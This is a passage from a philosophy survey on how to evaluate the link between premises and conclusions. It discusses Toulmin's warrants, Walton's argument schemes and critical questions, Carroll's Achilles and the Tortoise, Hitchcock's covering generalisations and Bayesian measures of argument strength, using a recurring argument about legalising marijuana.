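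She argues that the warrant has to stay implicit. Once a speaker states the conditional, it becomes a reason in a new argument, which relies on a further warrant, the logical rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". She also argues that if a general rule justified the step, we would need another argument from the rule to the conditional, which would need its own justification, and so on without end. She also points out that many different rules could justify the same step, as in Scriven's example of the red-haired woman.

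Pinto replies that a rule can justify a step by permitting it, without serving as a reason for the conditional. In a textbook proof, one column lists the statements and another gives the rule that justifies each one. The rule is not a line of the proof, but readers often cannot follow the proof without it. It also does not matter that several rules are available, because the evaluator needs only one that holds.

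Pinto mainly objects that the conditional does not explain what the data have to do with the conclusion. Suppose someone finds Harry's British passport. The passport shows that Harry is a British subject, so the conditional must be true, but it does not show that being born in Bermuda had anything to do with his being one. Bermejo-Luque allows that arguers can back their conditionals with general facts, which help to establish how relevant the data are. Pinto answers that these facts are Toulmin's warrants under the name "backing". Hitchcock similarly holds that to say a conclusion follows is to claim something more general than the argument's own conditional. The objection seems right. Bermejo-Luque's conditional could at most express the claim that the data support the conclusion, and an evaluator has to look beyond the conditional to test that claim.

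### Does calling it a rule change the verdict?

With a strict rule, it does not. Suppose an evaluator of the marijuana argument adopts the rule that if a drug is no more dangerous than a legal one, you may always infer that it should be legal. Any drug that is no more dangerous than a legal one but should stay illegal shows both that this rule is bad and that the corresponding premise is false, and evidence against either the rule or the premise is always evidence against the other.

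Warrants that hold only generally do produce different verdicts from deductivism. A deductivist has to account for the heated car before accepting the argument that we should put on a coat because it is cold. Toulmin could say that cold weather generally entitles us to draw that conclusion, and that the heated car is a rebuttal. But the verdicts differ because the deductivist requires validity and Toulmin does not, whether or not the generalisation is a premise. An evaluator could just as well add the premise "When it is cold, one should generally put on a coat" and accept the conclusion as presumably true, although the expanded argument would still not be valid, since today might be an exception.

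In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) rebuild the Bermuda example in a computer model of how arguments fare in a dialogue, making the warrant an ordinary premise beside Harry's birthplace. The argument fails, as it would for Toulmin, if a challenger defeats the warrant or shows that Harry has become an American citizen. Treating the warrant as a premise therefore doesn't change who wins in this example.

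To stop Lewis Carroll's regress, an evaluator has to use some rules without adding them to the premises. But this does not determine which rules. A deductivist can stop at the rules of logic, while Toulmin stops earlier, at rules about nationality or drugs.

The choice also affects what a critic says about the arguer. Govier complained that deductivism leaves no bad inferences. Warrants restore them, because a critic can say that no good rule takes us from Samantha's red hair to her being trustworthy, without attributing a foolish belief about redheads to anyone. An evaluator who thinks in terms of warrants may also be less likely to reject an argument after refuting only one candidate generalisation. That is a practical advantage, though Thomas's instruction to try every reasonable set of added premises should lead evaluators to look for alternatives too.

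### Argument schemes and their critical questions

Toulmin's method requires the evaluator to find a suitable rule for each argument. The philosopher Douglas Walton instead collected argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. He attached a set of critical questions to each scheme, an idea that came from Arthur Hastings. The evaluator identifies the kind of argument and asks the questions that go with it.

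The best-known example is argument from expert opinion. As Walton and Macagno present it, one premise is that a source is an expert in a subject that includes some proposition, and the other is that the source asserts the proposition. The conclusion is that we may plausibly take the proposition to be true. Suppose a supporter of legal marijuana quotes a toxicologist who says that marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol. The scheme has six critical questions:

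- **Expertise:** How credible is the toxicologist as an expert?
- **Field:** Is the danger of these drugs within the toxicologist's field?
- **Opinion:** What did the toxicologist actually say, and does it imply that marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol?
- **Trustworthiness:** Is the toxicologist personally reliable as a source?
- **Consistency:** Does the statement agree with what other experts say?
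- **Backup evidence:** Does the toxicologist have evidence for the statement?

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, explain that such questions apply a general standard, by which an argument is good if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The questions about field and opinion mostly test the premises. For example, a toxicologist who said only that marijuana causes fewer deaths may not have said that it is no more dangerous overall. The remaining questions test whether the premises, even if true, are enough, since a real expert who did make the statement may still have been guessing.

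Even good answers to all six questions would establish only the premise that marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol. Judging whether that is a reason to legalise it calls for a different scheme.

### Who has to answer a critical question?

Suppose an opponent of legalisation asks only whether the toxicologist is reliable. If we treat reliability as a hidden premise, the supporter has to defend it, and the argument fails until they do. If we treat unreliability as an exception, the argument stands until the opponent produces some evidence of it, such as an undisclosed payment from a cannabis company.

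Walton at first held that asking any appropriate critical question puts the burden on the arguer. Pinto objected that a perfunctory answer is often enough. Godden and Walton respond by distinguishing different ways of asking. Someone probing a plan may ask whether there are other ways to reach the goal, and the planner can reply, "None that I can think of. Can you?" If the questioner means that there is a better way, they have made a claim and should support it.

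Gordon and colleagues build this distinction into Carneades by dividing premises into types. The arguer must always support an ordinary premise. An assumption stands until someone questions it, and then the arguer must support it. An exception blocks the argument only if someone supports it, which is normally the critic's job. A statement counts as supported when the arguments for and against it meet the applicable standard of proof. The table shows when each type of premise allows the argument to go through.

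| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, not yet questioned | Only if it has support | Yes | Unless it has support |
| Questioned | Only if it has support | Only if it has support | Unless it has support |
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejected | No | No | Yes |

For argument from expert opinion, the ordinary premises are that the source is an expert in the relevant field and made the statement. Gordon and colleagues treat the source's credibility as an expert and the existence of evidence as assumptions, so merely asking about them puts the burden on the arguer. Unreliability and disagreement with other experts are exceptions, because it is easier to produce one instance of dishonesty than to prove there has never been any. They call this choice a matter of policy, and their general principle is to place the burden on whoever has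 better access to the evidence.

The standard of proof can also decide the outcome. Gordon and colleagues use a murder trial in which the defence accepts that the defendant killed with malice, and the prosecution has met its initial burden. The defence then claims self-defence, an exception, and calls a witness who says the victim attacked with a knife. Slight evidence is enough at this stage, so the murder charge no longer stands. The prosecution answers with a witness who says the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, the claim of self-defence survives in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the exception does not apply. In a civil case the defence would have the burden of persuasion, and the claim would fail.

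The testimony is the same in the two courts, so the difference cannot lie in how well it supports the claim of self-defence. The burden of proof settles what to conclude when the evidence leaves a question open. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer (2016) similarly objects that we can evaluate a written argument whose author is dead, and that whether its conclusion is true cannot depend on whether anybody asked a question. Gordon and colleagues allow that one person can play both roles, but a reader working alone still needs a rule for handling questions that the author can no longer answer.

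### Using schemes to find hidden premises

Walton, Reed and Macagno say that filling in implicit assumptions is one of the most valuable uses of argument schemes. Suppose a speaker says only, "Marijuana is no more dangerous than alcohol. Dr Smith says so." A deductivist could make this valid by adding that everything Dr Smith says is true. Someone who compares it with the scheme for expert opinion will instead add that Dr Smith is an expert on drugs, a much more modest claim that the speaker would probably accept.

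Pinto objects that we can recognise an appeal to expert opinion only if we already suppose that Dr Smith is an expert, so the scheme cannot be how we found the premise. Godden and Walton concede that recognising a scheme takes some prior analysis, which wording and context have to guide. They recommend treating the scheme as a hypothesis. If Dr Smith turns out to be a historian who has used both drugs, the speaker may have meant to cite personal experience, and the evaluator should try another scheme. Walton and colleagues also accept that reasonable people can disagree about what an argument implicitly assumes.

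This method supplies a missing fact about Dr Smith, but not a general statement connecting expert opinion with truth, because the scheme does not contain one. Lumer criticises Walton's schemes for leaving out such generalisations, which would link the particular reasons to the conclusion.

### The marijuana argument again

For the marijuana argument, Hitchcock lists several possible warrants, including the rules about alcohol alone and about anything legal that were earlier candidates for a hidden premise. The evaluator then asks whether any of them has backing. The backing for the Bermuda warrant is a law that anyone can look up. Overdose figures would not back a rule about which drugs should be legal, because they support only the premise about danger. Such a rule would need something like the principle that a government should not ban one activity while allowing a similar one unless it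 can point to a relevant difference.

A plausible warrant is that a recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should *presumably* be legal. Some objections that showed the argument to be invalid now become rebuttals, such as that legalising alcohol may have been a mistake, or that two legal drugs might do more harm than one. An opponent has to give some reason to believe these objections, not just say that they are possible. But drug policy, unlike nationality law, does not specify its own exceptions, so the evaluator still has to judge whether exceptions are rare enough to justify "presumably".

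The argument also looks like an argument from analogy. In Walton's scheme, two cases are similar, something is true of one, and so it is plausibly true of the other. The critical questions are whether differences between the cases undermine the similarity, whether the claim is really true of the original case, and whether another case is similar to the original but has a different outcome. An evaluator can do much of the assessment with these questions without formulating a principle about drugs. For instance, asking whether the claim is true of alcohol exposes the same gap as Gilbert's question about heroin and opium.

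The question about differences is harder to answer. Alcohol is a liquid that people usually drink, while marijuana is a plant that people often smoke. Smoking might be a relevant difference because it affects the lungs of other people in the room, but being a plant surely is not. To tell which differences are relevant, the evaluator needs some idea of what makes a drug fit to be legal, which is much of what the warrant was meant to express. With the scheme, the evaluator can apply this idea one case at a time without first stating it.

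### How much a scheme can do without the connection

Lumer's treatment of a related scheme, in which the source is merely in a position to know, shows that critical questions leave out the connection between premises and conclusion. He asks why the question about the source's honesty should not be another premise. Once it is, the remaining questions are only about whether the premises are true, and the argument is still not valid, because an honest person who is in a position to know may never have checked or may have forgotten the answer. Lumer therefore adds an explicit connection, that what honest people assert within their competence is true in about 95 per cent of cases. The figure is only illustrative, but some such claim has to be true if the scheme is any good.

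J. Anthony Blair, whose work Godden and Walton discuss, explains the force of argument schemes without using a percentage. Someone who accepts the premises of a good scheme but rejects the conclusion, without pointing to an exception, must believe in an exception for which there is no evidence. This is why it is unreasonable to dismiss the toxicologist for no reason. But the explanation assumes that the scheme already creates a strong presumption, and Pinto points out that each use of a scheme needs its own justification. Godden and Walton agree that context matters. They also say that an argument can survive all its critical questions and still be weak, since the questions cover only the typical ways such arguments go wrong. Critical questions are therefore better at finding faults in a link than at showing that it is strong.

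An argument can also fit more than one scheme. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), Blair imagines complaining of a sore knee and hearing from June, "take some ibuprofen–it's what your doctor prescribed". This fits both a scheme about doctors and treatments and a broader one about authorities and solutions to problems. Someone using the narrower scheme would naturally ask whether the patient has a condition that makes ibuprofen unsafe, a question that someone using the broader one might overlook. When schemes differ only in how general they are, it seems sensible to ask the questions from both, because either set can reveal a real fault in the argument.

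The marijuana argument is harder to evaluate because the two schemes require different things of the supporter. If it is an argument from analogy, the supporter has to show that alcohol should be legal. If it is an appeal to precedent, it may be enough that the law has long allowed alcohol, and an opponent would have to explain why the precedent should not count. The words "alcohol is legal" fit either reading. An evaluator who can't ask the supporter which one they meant has to assess the argument both ways, and may reach a different verdict on each.

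Other arguments fit no scheme on the list. The standard collection by Walton and colleagues has 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes, but Lumer guesses that it includes less than 1 per cent of those that someone could write in the same style. It omits arguments from historical sources, and the passage about Lavoisier and common sense, for which Govier needed five extra premises, is a fairly unusual historical argument. An evaluator could invent critical questions for it by thinking about how such reasoning tends to go wrong. For example, did Lavoisier's ideas reach ordinary people, or only chemists? But someone who can think of this question without a list must already have some sense of how the reasons are supposed to support the conclusion.

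## Judging directly whether the conclusion follows

Anyone who can think of a good critical question about Lavoisier without consulting a list is already judging, to some extent, whether the premises support the conclusion. If evaluators can do this in general, they may not need to write down a hidden premise or warrant first. The classic argument that people must sometimes judge whether a conclusion follows without one comes from a comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll.

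### Achilles and the Tortoise

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895, Achilles has just caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him about a piece of reasoning from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

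Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then imagines a reader who accepts A and B but doubts that Z follows from them. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as that reader and force him, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the claim he doubts, the argument's associated conditional. They call it C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, which a reader might also doubt, so they write it down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and still asks whether he has to accept Z. Achilles replies that logic would take him by the throat and force him. The Tortoise says that whatever logic tells him is worth writing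 down, and it becomes E. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise thinks they have written a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers, including C, which says that Z must be true if A and B are. He refuses only to infer Z from them, and Achilles cannot supply that inference by adding more premises. The dialogue therefore proves that not every rule of inference can be a premise. As Govier says, people must at some point have rules that are "used and not said". Achilles went wrong when he agreed to write down C, because A and B already entailed Z.

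It is still sometimes right to add a hidden premise. If the Tortoise had offered only A, Achilles would have been right to add B, because we can't learn anything about this triangle from A alone. B is a further fact that a reader can check, and adding it starts no regress. The same is true of the fact that the Olympic prize is a crown. Deductivists also avoid the regress, as long as they don't include the laws of logic among the premises.

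Govier extends Carroll's point to less strict kinds of reasoning. She thinks that when someone infers from examined cases to unexamined ones, we should not add the premise that unexamined cases are likely to resemble examined ones, because that would turn a method of reasoning into one of the reasons. Carroll's regress alone does not establish this, since an evaluator could add the premise once and stop there. But Govier also holds that a missing premise should bear "particularly and usefully" on the argument at hand. A principle shared by every argument of a kind does not help anyone tell the good ones from the bad.

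Carroll's earlier paper on a logical paradox drew immediate responses from logicians, but *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* drew none in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to it. Philosophers now treat the Tortoise paper as a classic.

### From Monday to Tuesday

Philosophers of logic used to argue about whether "This is red, so it is coloured" needs the further premise that whatever is red is coloured. Govier reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson answered that it does not. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so the stated premise is enough.

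Gilbert Ryle made a similar point in 1950 about the argument "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday". According to Hitchcock, Ryle argued that "If today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" is the principle by which we draw the conclusion, not an unstated premise. Ryle compared knowing such a statement to having a railway ticket, which entitles the holder to make a journey. Charles Peirce had already written in the nineteenth century that people reason in accordance with "leading principles", not from them.

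Wilfrid Sellars generalised the idea, holding that besides formal rules of inference, which apply whatever the subject, there are material rules, which depend on the subject and help determine what descriptive words mean. Philosophers now call the resulting relation between premises and conclusion material consequence, a name that Hitchcock traces to Sellars's papers of 1948 and 1953. On this view, someone who knows that today is Monday but sees no reason to think that tomorrow is Tuesday has not fully grasped the word "Monday", rather than missing a premise. Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning on Sellars's idea, in which the word "if" lets people state as a claim an inference that they could already make without it.

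This works well for days of the week, but a legislator can understand the words "legal" and "dangerous" and still reject the marijuana argument. Hitchcock also uses the example that there is no life on Mars because its atmosphere is in a static equilibrium. If that conclusion follows, it follows because no planet with such an atmosphere has life, and finding that out takes chemistry and biology as well as knowing what the words mean. So applying material consequence to ordinary arguments requires an account of when a conclusion follows that does not rest on meaning alone.

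### Hitchcock's definition

Hitchcock has given the most detailed account of this kind. In *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?* (1998), he argues that it does. The mistake, he says, is to think that a conclusion can follow definitely only by logic, because people who think so have to suppose that almost every arguer has left something out.

*Inference Claims* (Hitchcock, 2011) gives the full definition. A conclusion follows if the argument has an acceptable covering generalisation that rules out acceptable premises together with an unacceptable conclusion. The generalisation must hold in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones, and must not hold merely because the premises could never be acceptable or the conclusion could never be unacceptable. Hitchcock writes "acceptable" rather than "true" because some people doubt that claims about what we ought to do are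 true or false.

The condition about premises that could never be acceptable excludes some valid arguments. "You are sitting and you are not sitting, so Tom is in the corner" is valid because its premise cannot be true, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that Tom is in the corner.

Hitchcock illustrates the condition about hypothetical cases with the argument that Napoleon was short because he ruled France and was exiled to Elba. If Napoleon was short, as Hitchcock assumes, then every ruler of France who was exiled to Elba was short, because he was the only one. The argument therefore has a true covering generalisation, but its conclusion does not follow, because Jacques Chirac, a tall president of France, would not have become short if he had been exiled to Elba. Similarly, every president of the United States had been a man when Hitchcock was writing, but nobody could infer from Lincoln's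 presidency that Lincoln was a man. If Walter Mondale had won the 1984 election and died in office, a woman, Vice-President Geraldine Ferraro, would have become president.

The test matters because of how we come to know these generalisations. The only way to find out that all the presidents had been men was to check each of them, including Lincoln, so the generalisation can't help anyone who doesn't already know the conclusion. By contrast, "Obama lives in the White House, so he lives in Washington", written while Obama was president, passes the test, because if John McCain had lived there, he would have lived in Washington too. It isn't a law of nature that everyone who lives in the White House lives in Washington, since the White House could have been built elsewhere, but we can know it without checking each resident's address.

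Hitchcock admits that the test gives an awkward result for "This sphere is pure gold, so its diameter is less than a mile." The covering generalisation is presumably true, because gold is scarce and expensive, but it fails in hypothetical cases, since a gold sphere four miles around would be more than a mile across. Hitchcock concludes that the argument needs an unstated premise after all, that every gold sphere is less than a mile across. Hitchcock replies that people seldom argue this way. In two random samples containing more than 100 inferences, Hitchcock could construct a generalisation that would apparently hold in hypothetical cases for all but one. Hitchcock made these judgements alone, and says that at least two independent judges would be needed to confirm them.

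The test can be applied to the marijuana argument by supposing that chemists invented 50 new recreational drugs, each no more dangerous than alcohol. Someone who would legalise marijuana but not all 50 does not accept the principle as it stands, and might say that each additional legal drug adds to the total harm. The legislator has the same worry about two legal drugs, but the hypothetical case makes it harder to ignore.

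Arguments like the one about the coat need a weaker generalisation. Hitchcock allows generalisations that hold only for the most part, or other things being equal, and the wording of the conclusion determines how strong the generalisation has to be. A caller to a radio programme said that a puppy from a breeder who is only in it for profit starts out with "maybe not a good head start". Because of the "maybe", the argument needs only some such puppies to start badly. Replying to a critic, MacPherson, Hitchcock agreed that many good arguments have conclusions that are not strict consequences of their premises, either formal or material, and relied on such weaker generalisations to cover them.

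### Do reasoners notice leaving anything out?

Hitchcock's most direct objection to hidden premises is that people are not aware of omitting them. Readers can test this by drawing an ordinary inference and asking whether they left a premise unstated. The traditional explanation, that speakers save time by omitting what their audience already knows, seems especially odd when somebody is reasoning alone, because the reasoner is the only audience.

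This is a good objection to the claim that people deliberately drop a premise. It is weaker against the claim that they depend on a belief they have not put into words, because people seldom notice everything they depend on. People who failed at the nine-dot puzzle were presumably not aware of assuming that the lines had to stay inside the square, and reasoners are not usually aware of following a covering generalisation. Introspection therefore gives little reason to prefer an unstated rule to an unstated premise, though it does count against telling an arguer with confidence what they "really" assumed.

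### The sign for Chicago

Ennis challenged the idea that every good inference depends on a generalisation. Once, when Michael Scriven was driving and they were looking for Detroit airport, Ennis said that they should turn right because the sign to the right said "Chicago". In 2009 he wrote to Hitchcock, "There was no generalization there", and added that he would resist one. He thought the unstated premise was at most the associated conditional about that sign and that turning.

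The obvious generalisation, that people should turn wherever a sign says "Chicago", is absurd, because most drivers who pass such a sign are not going that way. Even Ennis and Scriven should not have followed every sign for Chicago, because the one at the airport exit would have taken them off the road to the city.

Hitchcock answers by filling in the situation. The two philosophers had crossed the Ambassador Bridge from a conference in Windsor, Ontario, and were on the I-96, trying to join the I-94 to the airport. The sign stood before the junction and gave Chicago as the I-94's westward destination. The generalisation then becomes that anyone who has come over the bridge onto the I-96 and wants the I-94 to the airport should turn right where the sign says "Chicago". It holds for other drivers in the same position, including imaginary ones, but does not apply to a driver who wants to stay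 on the I-96.

Hitchcock concedes to the tradition of hidden premises that an evaluator may have to add what Ennis and Scriven both knew, since somebody who was not in the car needs to know it too. The added facts narrow the range of cases in which the generalisation has to hold, but they do not make the argument valid.

This generalisation is nearly the associated conditional with the names removed, but removing them shows which features of the situation matter. For example, it matters where the drivers were going, but not that they were philosophers in a rented car. The generalisation therefore adds something to the conditional, even if a critic might object that it is too narrow to be much of a generalisation.

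The more serious difficulty is distinguishing context from a hidden premise. Hitchcock's *‘So’* (2007) discusses an example from Bermejo-Luque: "Socrates is hungry, so he didn't have breakfast this morning." Hitchcock supplies the context that it is 10 a.m. and that Socrates usually has breakfast before then, but never so early that he would be hungry again by 10. A deductivist would add almost exactly that last fact as the missing premise. The speaker may well have left it out because the listener already knew it, which was Aristotle's explanation for omitted premises. So for arguments tied to a particular occasion, Hitchcock and the deductivists may add the same facts and disagree mainly about whether the result has to be valid.

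Hitchcock "strongly" suspects that all such arguments can be treated this way, but has not shown it. John Woods gives the example "It's raining, so Eveline won't be driving to Calgary". A friend who has known Eveline for years might be right about this without being able to list the facts about her, the road and the rain that make it so.

### Does the layout create the gap?

Don Levi thinks that even supplying the context concedes too much to the usual method. In *The Case of the Missing Premise* (1995), he argues that premises seem to be missing only because logicians insist on rewriting arguments as a list of premises and a conclusion. When a Greek speaker said that Doreius had won at Olympia, the audience already knew that the prize was a crown, so the argument lacked nothing until a logician rewrote it as a list addressed to nobody in particular.

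Levi's main example is a real 1980 letter to the advice column Dear Abby. A woman planned to give birth in front of her three-year-old son. Martha, a nurse who had assisted in at least 5,000 births, objected that fathers in the delivery room were a nuisance who might faint, and that nobody needed hysterical children there as well. Levi tries supplying the premise that family members do not do well at births, but this covers home births, which Martha seems never to have considered. Levi infers that Martha worked in large hospitals where nobody made families feel welcome. But if the premise is limited to such places, it hardly bears on a birth planned for somewhere else, and Martha's argument becomes absurd. Each version is one she did not claim or would not defend. Levi would rather consider how the mother might respond, and how Martha might answer her.

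Levi shows that a list can misrepresent what somebody said, but not that the list created the fault in Martha's argument. Martha applied her experience of one kind of setting to all settings. Levi found this weakness in the link between Martha's experience and her conclusion by reading the letter carefully, and an evaluator can point it out with or without a list.

Levi's criticism of Govier is more damaging because it changes a verdict. Govier treated Garrett Hardin's remark about the twentieth child as an argument for sterilising women at whatever point population control requires, and called the inference a mistake. Levi points out that Hardin's main case for compulsory sterilisation rested on other claims in the editorial, that voluntary measures would fail and that other compulsory measures would be worse. The thought experiment answered readers who found the idea shocking. If it was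 meant to show only that these readers did not object to sterilisation in *every* case, the inference is much better than Govier allowed, although a reader could still be shocked by sterilisation after the twentieth child. An evaluator therefore has to find out which conclusion the arguer was drawing before judging whether it follows.

Levi also complains that Hitchcock discusses the marijuana argument without quoting anyone who made it. This is fair, because a campaigner might use the same words only to answer the claim that marijuana is uniquely dangerous. But people do ask whether a comparison with alcohol supports legalisation in general, and they can reasonably discuss this without a particular speaker in mind.

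### Analogies and parallel arguments

Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, thinks the right way to assess many analogies is to judge directly whether the conclusion follows. She treats them as a distinct type of argument, neither inductive nor in need of a hidden premise that would make them valid. She credits the philosopher John Wisdom, who thought that reasoning case by case was the most basic kind. Freeman (2013), in *Govier's A Priori Analogy and Ground Adequacy*, sets out the pattern Govier has in mind: two cases share certain features, the first deserves a certain verdict, and therefore so does the second.

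Govier discusses an argument that insanity is a proper defence to murder because a driver whose brakes fail is not guilty of careless driving. James Gough and Christopher Tindale had added the hidden premise that the two situations are comparable. Govier replies that the evaluator's task is to judge whether they are comparable. Making their comparability a premise adds nothing, just as a valid argument gains nothing from the premise that one may draw conclusions from valid arguments.

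An evaluator can compare the cases directly, without a general theory of responsibility. The driver did not choose to hit the other car, and a killer who was out of touch with reality may not have understood what they were doing. But drivers have a duty to maintain their brakes, and a driver who had ignored a warning light would be careless. So the evaluator might ask whether the killer had also ignored warnings, for example by refusing treatment.

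Deductivists answer that moral analogies rest on a general principle that covers both cases. Shecaira defended such a scheme, proposed by Bruce Waller, but Bermejo-Luque (2014) objects that it would classify many good analogical arguments as bad. The disagreement is partly about whether the principle has to be formulated before the cases are compared. Someone who says that the warning light matters has to say the same about other drivers who ignore warnings, and so makes a small general commitment. But they arrive at this commitment by comparing the cases, without having to formulate it beforehand.

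Parallel arguments, like the one about the new cars, can test other kinds of inference in the same way. The critic often begins "You might as well say..." Hitchcock's number examples show how this differs from checking whether the conclusion is true. Someone argues that 79,974 is divisible by 9 because it is divisible by 3. The conclusion is true, since 9 times 8,886 is 79,974. But one might as well say that 12 is divisible by 9 because it is divisible by 3, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

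The critic has not stated a rule about division or attributed one to the arguer. But Hitchcock holds that this method works only because inference is general. If a conclusion follows from its premises, similar conclusions follow from similar premises, and the critic has found a case where a similar conclusion does not follow.

Outside arithmetic, the arguer can usually reply that the cases differ in some relevant way. If a critic compares marijuana use to driving without a seat belt, a supporter of legal marijuana can say that the argument was about drugs. The critic then has to show that the difference does not matter or find a closer parallel, such as heroin and opium. The exchange can go on for some time, and both sides learn more from each reply about what the arguer is relying on.

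Parallel arguments are better for rejecting an inference than for accepting one, since a critic may have failed to think of a counterexample. In the White House example, we are confident that there are no counterexamples because we know where the building is. We would express this knowledge as a warrant, so it is harder to do without the warrant when defending an inference than when rejecting one.

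### The warrant under another name?

Hitchcock's evaluator still has to look for a covering generalisation, so one can reasonably ask whether this is direct assessment. Pinto's *Evaluating Inferences* (2006) discusses Hitchcock's account when asking what form warrants should take. Hitchcock agrees in the 2007 paper that a covering generalisation is "equivalent in force" to a warrant, and in the 2011 paper allows people who insist on validity to treat it as an unstated premise.

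Hitchcock replies that an arguer who says "so" claims only that *some* suitable generalisation holds, not that any particular one does. "Everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject" would support the claim that Harry's nationality follows from his birthplace, but it is not what that claim means.

Hitchcock's approach answers Govier's complaint that generalisations commit arguers to more than they said, because it does not attribute any particular generalisation to the arguer. Someone following it still has to search through much the same candidates as Thomas's students, but does not have to work out which one the arguer had in mind. Hitchcock calls constructing an implicit premise "a superfluous spinning of wheels". This is true for someone who would otherwise have tried to identify the arguer's premise, but much less so for a deductivist who was only testing the inference.

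Hitchcock also answers Bermejo-Luque's objection that using general rules to justify inferences leads to an endless regress. He argues that the regress becomes harmless after a few levels. To get from "Everyone born in Bermuda is a British subject" to "Some suitable generalisation holds", we need only the principle that if a particular generalisation holds, then some generalisation does, and no sensible person asks for a justification of that principle. Hitchcock's earlier answer, based on Toulmin, was that people need to justify an inference only when somebody challenges them. The Tortoise is a problem for that answer because he never stops challenging, but the later answer allows Achilles to say that some things are too obvious to need defending.

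### Relying on a rule without stating it

Hitchcock's account is most plausible as an account of what it is for a conclusion to follow, which is a different question from how an evaluator finds out that it follows. Fluent English speakers can hear that "She have left" is wrong, although many could not state the rule for the verb. Similarly, every good inference may have a suitable covering generalisation, and people may often be able to recognise a good inference without finding the generalisation.

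Hitchcock's own method depends on being able to judge directly whether a conclusion follows. In the Napoleon example, Hitchcock judged that the conclusion did not follow before looking for the reason. Earlier definitions, including Hitchcock's own, implied that it did follow, so Hitchcock rejected them and added the condition about hypothetical cases to fit the judgement. Hitchcock could not have made that judgement first if people could judge inferences only by applying a stated rule.

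Reasoning involves more than having one thought after another. Hearing that today is Monday might remind someone of an unpaid bill, but they have not *inferred* anything about the bill. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposes that to infer, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this.

Boghossian's condition requires the reasoner to have some view of the link between premises and conclusion, but that view is about the argument rather than a hidden premise in it. Thomson, whom Govier quotes on this point, accepts that someone who reasons "p, so q" must believe that p is a reason for q, but denies that this makes the belief a suppressed premise. If it were one, the reasoner would need a further belief about whether the longer list of premises supported the conclusion, and so on, like the premises Achilles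 keeps adding to his notebook. The Tortoise says that he accepts C, but he does not draw Z because of it, so he does not meet Boghossian's condition however many statements he accepts.

The condition does not seem to require a warrant either. Ennis took the sign for Chicago to support turning right, and could do so without thinking of any rule about motorways. In *Inference Claims as Assertions*, McKeon (2021) argues that a speaker who gives an argument asserts, rather than merely implies, that the conclusion follows. If McKeon is right, a critic who says "That doesn't follow" contradicts something the speaker has asserted, and does not need to find an unstated premise to contradict.

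The critic may still have to give a reason. If two people judge the marijuana argument directly and disagree about whether the conclusion follows, their judgments alone don't help them persuade each other. One of them could propose a principle, or describe the 50 new drugs and ask whether they should all be legal. They can discuss the drugs without first agreeing on a principle.

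## Treating the strength of the link as a probability

Two people who disagree about whether marijuana should be legalised because alcohol is legal may differ only on how much weight the comparison deserves. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) propose expressing such differences by rating an argument on how far its premises should change someone's belief in the conclusion. Their account is Bayesian, meaning that it treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on new evidence using Bayes' theorem. The evaluator estimates how the stated premises bear on the conclusion without adding any premises.

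### One update

Suppose someone argues that a drug is toxic because it produced a toxic effect in a test. Before hearing about the test, a listener thought the drug had a 30 per cent chance of being toxic. The test produces the effect with 80 per cent of toxic drugs and 20 per cent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the premise if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false, which here is 80/20, or 4.

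Out of 1,000 drugs like this one, about 300 would be toxic, and 240 of those would show the effect. Of the 700 harmless drugs, 140 would show it too. So 240 of the 380 drugs that show the effect are toxic, and the listener's belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.63. The calculation is quicker with odds, since 3 to 7 multiplied by 4 is 12 to 7.

A more sceptical listener who started at 5 per cent would end at about 17 per cent. The two listeners still disagree about the drug, but they agree that the test result multiplies the odds by 4. Hahn and Oaksford therefore distinguish how convinced an argument leaves us from how much it changes our minds. The likelihood ratio measures the change, so it is the better measure of the link. In the argument from two plus two to Ulan Bator, the conclusion is almost certain given the premise, but it was just as certain without it. The likelihood ratio is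 1, so the premise gives no support. Hahn and Oaksford likewise explain that "God exists, because God exists" is a bad argument, though valid, because it changes nobody's belief.

Arguments of the same form can have very different strengths. With the test above, the reverse argument, that a drug is not toxic because the test showed no toxic effect, also has a likelihood ratio of 4, in favour of the drug's being harmless. A careless test might produce the effect with only 10 per cent of toxic drugs and 2.5 per cent of harmless ones. A positive result would still have a ratio of 4, but a negative result would have a ratio of only about 1.08, because the test would probably have missed a toxic drug anyway. Hahn and Oaksford similarly explain why it is so weak to argue that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Our tests for ghosts are poor, and most people thought ghosts unlikely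 to begin with.

For conclusions about what to do, Hahn and Oaksford also consider how good or bad the outcomes would be. If legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and listening to reggae, the increase in heroin use would be a far stronger argument against legalisation. To evaluate the comparison with alcohol, one can ask how much learning its two premises should raise someone's belief that marijuana ought to be legal. If one person says "a little" and another says "a lot", Bayes' theorem makes clear what they disagree about, though it does not supply the answer.

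### Scoring the associated conditional instead

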